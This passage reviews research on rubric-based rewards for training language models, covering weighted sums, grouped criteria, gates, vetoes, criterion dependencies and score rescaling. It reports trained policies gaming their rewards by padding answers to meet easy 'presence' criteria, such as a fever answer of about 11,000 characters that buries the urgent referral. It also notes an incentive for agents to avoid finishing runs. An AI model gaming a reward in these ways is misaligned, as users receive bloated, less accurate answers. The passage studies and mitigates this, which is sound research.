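| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric, but their prompt included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a shorter, fully accurate answer above one that lists many items with several mistakes. This may have increased their preference for the original model, but it cannot explain why the trained model's answers were so much longer, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086 for the original.

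Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' contents are responsible. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated, off-topic or subtly false.

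Criteria that required the judge to check whether an answer was true had 3.6% of the weight, and the policy satisfied slightly more of them after training. The reward gave correctness the right sign, but too little weight to prevent the decline.

The researchers caution that this analysis is correlational, since they did not retrain with a different mix of criteria. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). The added errors seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

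They repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They describe the smaller drop as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, since those about correctness or things to avoid make up 22.5% of the total weight. But they tested the same policy, which had never trained on those criteria, so their balance cannot have changed how it wrote. A likelier explanation is that its answers lengthened less on these prompts, reaching 3,444 characters.

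The four runs give a rough estimate of how much each cause matters. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The remaining decline is an upper estimate of the harm from missing or underweighted criteria, because the strong judge still made some mistakes.

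### Why omitted qualities can decline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a theoretical account of rewards that leave something out. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person values L attributes of the world, and the person's true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
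- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The reward is continuous and strictly increasing in J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.
- The optimiser keeps raising the reward until it approaches the highest possible value.

Such a reward is monotone in every attribute, including the ones it ignores.

The central step of the proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the state with the highest reward had an ignored attribute above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the reward unchanged and free some resources. The optimiser could use those resources to increase a rewarded attribute, which would raise the reward. This contradicts the assumption that the reward was already as high as possible, so every ignored attribute must be at its minimum in that state.

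Training a policy against a monotone reward can first raise true utility and then lower it. Let completeness c and accuracy a share a budget of 10, so that c + a ≤ 10, and let true utility be √c + √a. The reward is c alone. The policy starts at c = 2 and a = 4, where utility is 3.41. It can first raise c to 6 using the unused budget, which raises utility to 4.45. After that, it can raise c only by giving up accuracy. The reward is highest at c = 10 and a = 0, where utility is 3.16, lower than at the start.

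If true utility were ln c + ln a instead, it would fall without limit as accuracy approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove necessary and sufficient conditions for utility to become arbitrarily low. A reviewer of their NeurIPS 2020 paper summarised these conditions roughly as requiring that the possible states include an arbitrarily bad region.

Other NeurIPS reviewers questioned how well the results apply to real systems, and language models fit the assumptions only partly. Conciseness competes with completeness because each added point makes an answer longer, but accuracy need not suffer, since a long answer can be entirely true. Real training also stops after a limited number of steps and often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the neglected qualities fell but did not reach the bottom of the scale.

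The theorem still gives another reason to set minimum weights in a sign-constrained regression, because a criterion with zero weight counts as an ignored attribute. The minimum may have to be substantial for a criterion that competes with others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes can improve if the reward covers every attribute or if the person can revise it over time. With a rubric, the person can do this by watching what the policy does and adding criteria for the faults that appear.

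### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

The fever example shows a separate problem. The rubric does include urgent care, but an answer that omits it can recover the lost credit by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and argues that adding up the verdicts is a main reason rubric training fails.

Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and scored on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each example, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. After training on a weighted-sum reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of that drop came within the first 50 of 300 steps. When asked about a baby's fever, the trained policy wrote almost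 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore raise its reward substantially by making both changes.

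A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed value, however hard it is to meet. If a policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, raising pᵢ by 0.1 always adds 0.1 × wᵢ / Σw to its expected reward when all the weights are positive. The policy can therefore increase its reward most easily by meeting the easiest criteria more often. Diminishing returns on each criterion, as in a lattice calibrator, would not help with yes-or-no verdicts, because each criterion is either met or not, with no levels in between.

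Length was not the main cause of the low appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Changing the weights did not help either, and appropriateness was 25.3. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

The collapse also depended on the field. On a comparable test in four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Mentioning an item earned little or nothing in science and writing, where the criteria required more than a mention. Compensation is therefore a risk of weighted sums, and the harm it does depends on what the criteria require.

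### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

reward = Σ (group weight × product of the verdicts in the group) / Σ group weights

Here a verdict is 1 when the answer has a desirable quality or avoids a fault. In the fever example, suppose urgent care and avoiding the unnecessary test have a total weight of 9, and the three easy suggestions have a total weight of 6. Answer A, which gives the critical advice, now scores higher, with 9/15 = 0.6 against 6/15 = 0.4 for answer B.

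Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from each improvement. If it meets three criteria independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its chance of earning the group's credit is their product, 0.162. Raising one of the easy probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.018, while raising the hard one by 0.1 adds 0.081. In a weighted sum with equal weights, all three improvements would be worth the same.

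After grouping, ProRubric uses a language model to rewrite each group as a single description that ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit. The table shows medical results averaged over three training runs. Most results varied by 1 to 4 points across runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
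| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, so compensation probably explains a good part of the loss, but not all of it. Group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Some of the remaining loss may come from criteria that nobody wrote, which is the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour.

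The formula is monotone in every verdict because a product of zeros and ones cannot fall when one factor rises. But in practice the judge reads the description and returns one verdict for the whole group, and that verdict is not guaranteed to improve when an answer meets another criterion. The monotonicity guarantee therefore covers only the group verdicts.

In the last row of the table, a single overall score with no guaranteed directions did as well as ProRubric and much better than the fully monotone sum, which weakens the case for guaranteeing directions. Putting all the criteria in one group did about as well on appropriateness, at 36.9, but covered less. About two-thirds of the time, all the answers sampled for a prompt got the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

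### Gates and vetoes

A gate sets the whole reward to 0 if an answer fails the essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for questions about images. Criterion scores range from 0 to 1, and the reward is their weighted sum multiplied by the gate. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. With a gate on urgent care, answer A in the fever example keeps its reward of 0.60 and answer B gets 0.

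The reward remains monotone because the weights are not negative and raising an essential score can open the gate but never close it. Yu and colleagues also rescale each score relative to the other answers sampled for the same prompt. Raising an answer's score still cannot lower its reward if the other answers stay fixed, but its reward can fall if another answer improves.

The method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 visual benchmarks on three training sets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on final answers alone. Because the criteria, checking method, rescaling and gate all changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed. A program could also check the answers to many of the criteria exactly, which makes a strict gate safer.

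Gates work less well when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a satisfied criterion 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an answer that meets eight essential criteria will pass all eight checks only 66% of the time. Gates also give the policy nothing to learn from when every sampled answer fails an essential criterion, because all the answers get 0, including those that came closest to passing.

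A veto can remove the reward for known forms of reward hacking. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria during training that detect reward hacking, and multiplies the reward by 0 if an answer fails any of them. This is monotone only if the reward is never negative, because failing a check would raise a reward of −0.3 to 0.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this fault with a one-sided veto:

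new reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the original reward, and v is 1 if a check detects a known trick and 0 otherwise. When the check detects a trick, a reward of 0.8 falls to 0, while a reward of −0.3 stays the same. The new reward never decreases as z increases, and detecting a trick never increases it. Images that avoid the trick get no bonus, so the check does not give the policy another score to maximize.

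A fixed penalty can break monotonicity if it is milder than the worst score a run could otherwise get. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use software tools safely, with rubric scores from −1 to 1 and an extra penalty on a whole category if the agent breaks a strict rule in it. A run that exceeds its length limit gets −0.5, while a finished run that fails every criterion gets −1, so an agent heading for a score below −0.5 would score higher by never finishing. The method still worked well overall, cutting Qwen3-8B's average risk on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, though its score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. Scoring unfinished runs below the worst possible score for a finished run would remove the incentive not to finish.

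### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds. For example, citing evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these relationships as a graph and reduce the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on probably fails. With one such dependency, the adjusted score is

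q = p × (q′ + (1 − q′)λ)

where p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q′ is the adjusted score for the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that criterion fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. If an answer scores 0.9 for citing evidence but only 0.1 for factual grounding, a strong dependency cuts the 0.9 to about 0.25. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

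Lv and colleagues call their model monotone because a higher score on one criterion can only raise the adjusted scores of the criteria that depend on it. The total reward can still fall, because some of those dependent criteria may be faults with negative weights. Suppose giving specific treatment advice has a weight of 2, and omitting a warning about uncertainty has a weight of −3 but applies only to answers that give advice. An answer with neither advice nor a warning scores 0. Adding the advice earns 2 but triggers the penalty, so the total falls to −1.

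The designers may want that reversal if they consider medical advice without a warning worse than no advice. If they don't want it, they can require the weight on advice to be at least as large as the penalties it can activate. For a graph with one layer of dependencies, this restores monotonicity, but advice without a warning can then never score lower than no advice.

The table gives average scores over three benchmarks (medicine, writing and law), with three training runs for each method. Hard gating uses the same graph but removes all credit from a criterion when another criterion it depends on fails.

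| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gating | Soft dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, was too noisy for it. Soft dependencies did best. People compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred those from soft dependencies to those from the weighted sum in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. The content of the graph also mattered, since randomly rewired dependencies scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, slightly below the 56.7 scored with no graph.

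Lv and colleagues also tested a monotone alternative. They rewrote each dependent criterion to include its condition, such as "cites evidence for claims that are factually correct", and then used an ordinary weighted sum. The average across both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for soft dependencies. Designers who want each verdict to always move the reward in the same direction can therefore keep more than half of the gain from soft dependencies by writing the conditions into the criteria.

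### Rescaling the judge's scores

A judge can also distort a weighted sum if its scores separate answers more widely on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The scores measure the judge's confidence in "yes" over "no" and have no fixed limits. If urgent care has a gain of 2 and suggesting fluids has a gain of 20, then under equal weights, suggesting fluids adds ten times as much to the sum on average.

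Correcting the scores by dividing each one by its gain made the reward less accurate in five of six comparisons with Mistral-7B as the judge. The researchers calculated the gains from the true labels and measured accuracy as the share of answer sets that the reward put entirely in the right order. In one comparison, that share fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

Part of the reason is that dividing a score by a smaller gain leaves larger errors in it. If the judge's typical error is 2 points on both criteria, the error after rescaling is 0.1 for fluids and 1 for urgent care, so noise in the urgent care score can dominate the ranking.

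Dividing the judge's score by a positive gain keeps the reward increasing in that score. If the gain is negative, the judge tends to give higher scores to answers that fail the criterion. Dividing by it makes the reward fall as the judge's score rises, so the reward follows the real quality better. A sign constraint on the score would prevent this correction. Developers need reliable labels to find such a criterion, and they could also use those labels to correct the judge.

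The researchers' method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it splits the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. The share of correctly ordered sets rose from 75.3% to 77.2% in the same test. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts, with the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On a separate writing benchmark, the original model scored 43.3, a policy trained on the raw scores scored 45.8, and one trained on the clipped scores scored 52.2.

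Clipping to a fixed interval is monotone, but here the interval depends on the scores. Suppose one answer scores 5.4 and 10 on two criteria, and the only other answer scores 0 and 1. The high cluster contains just the 10, so the upper limit is 10 and the first answer's average is 7.7. If its lower score rises to 5.6, that score joins the high cluster, the upper limit drops to 7.8, and the average falls to 6.7. The improved answer still ranks first of the two, but its lead is smaller. Keeping the interval fixed would restore monotonicity, but the interval would no longer adapt to the judge's scores as the policy changes.
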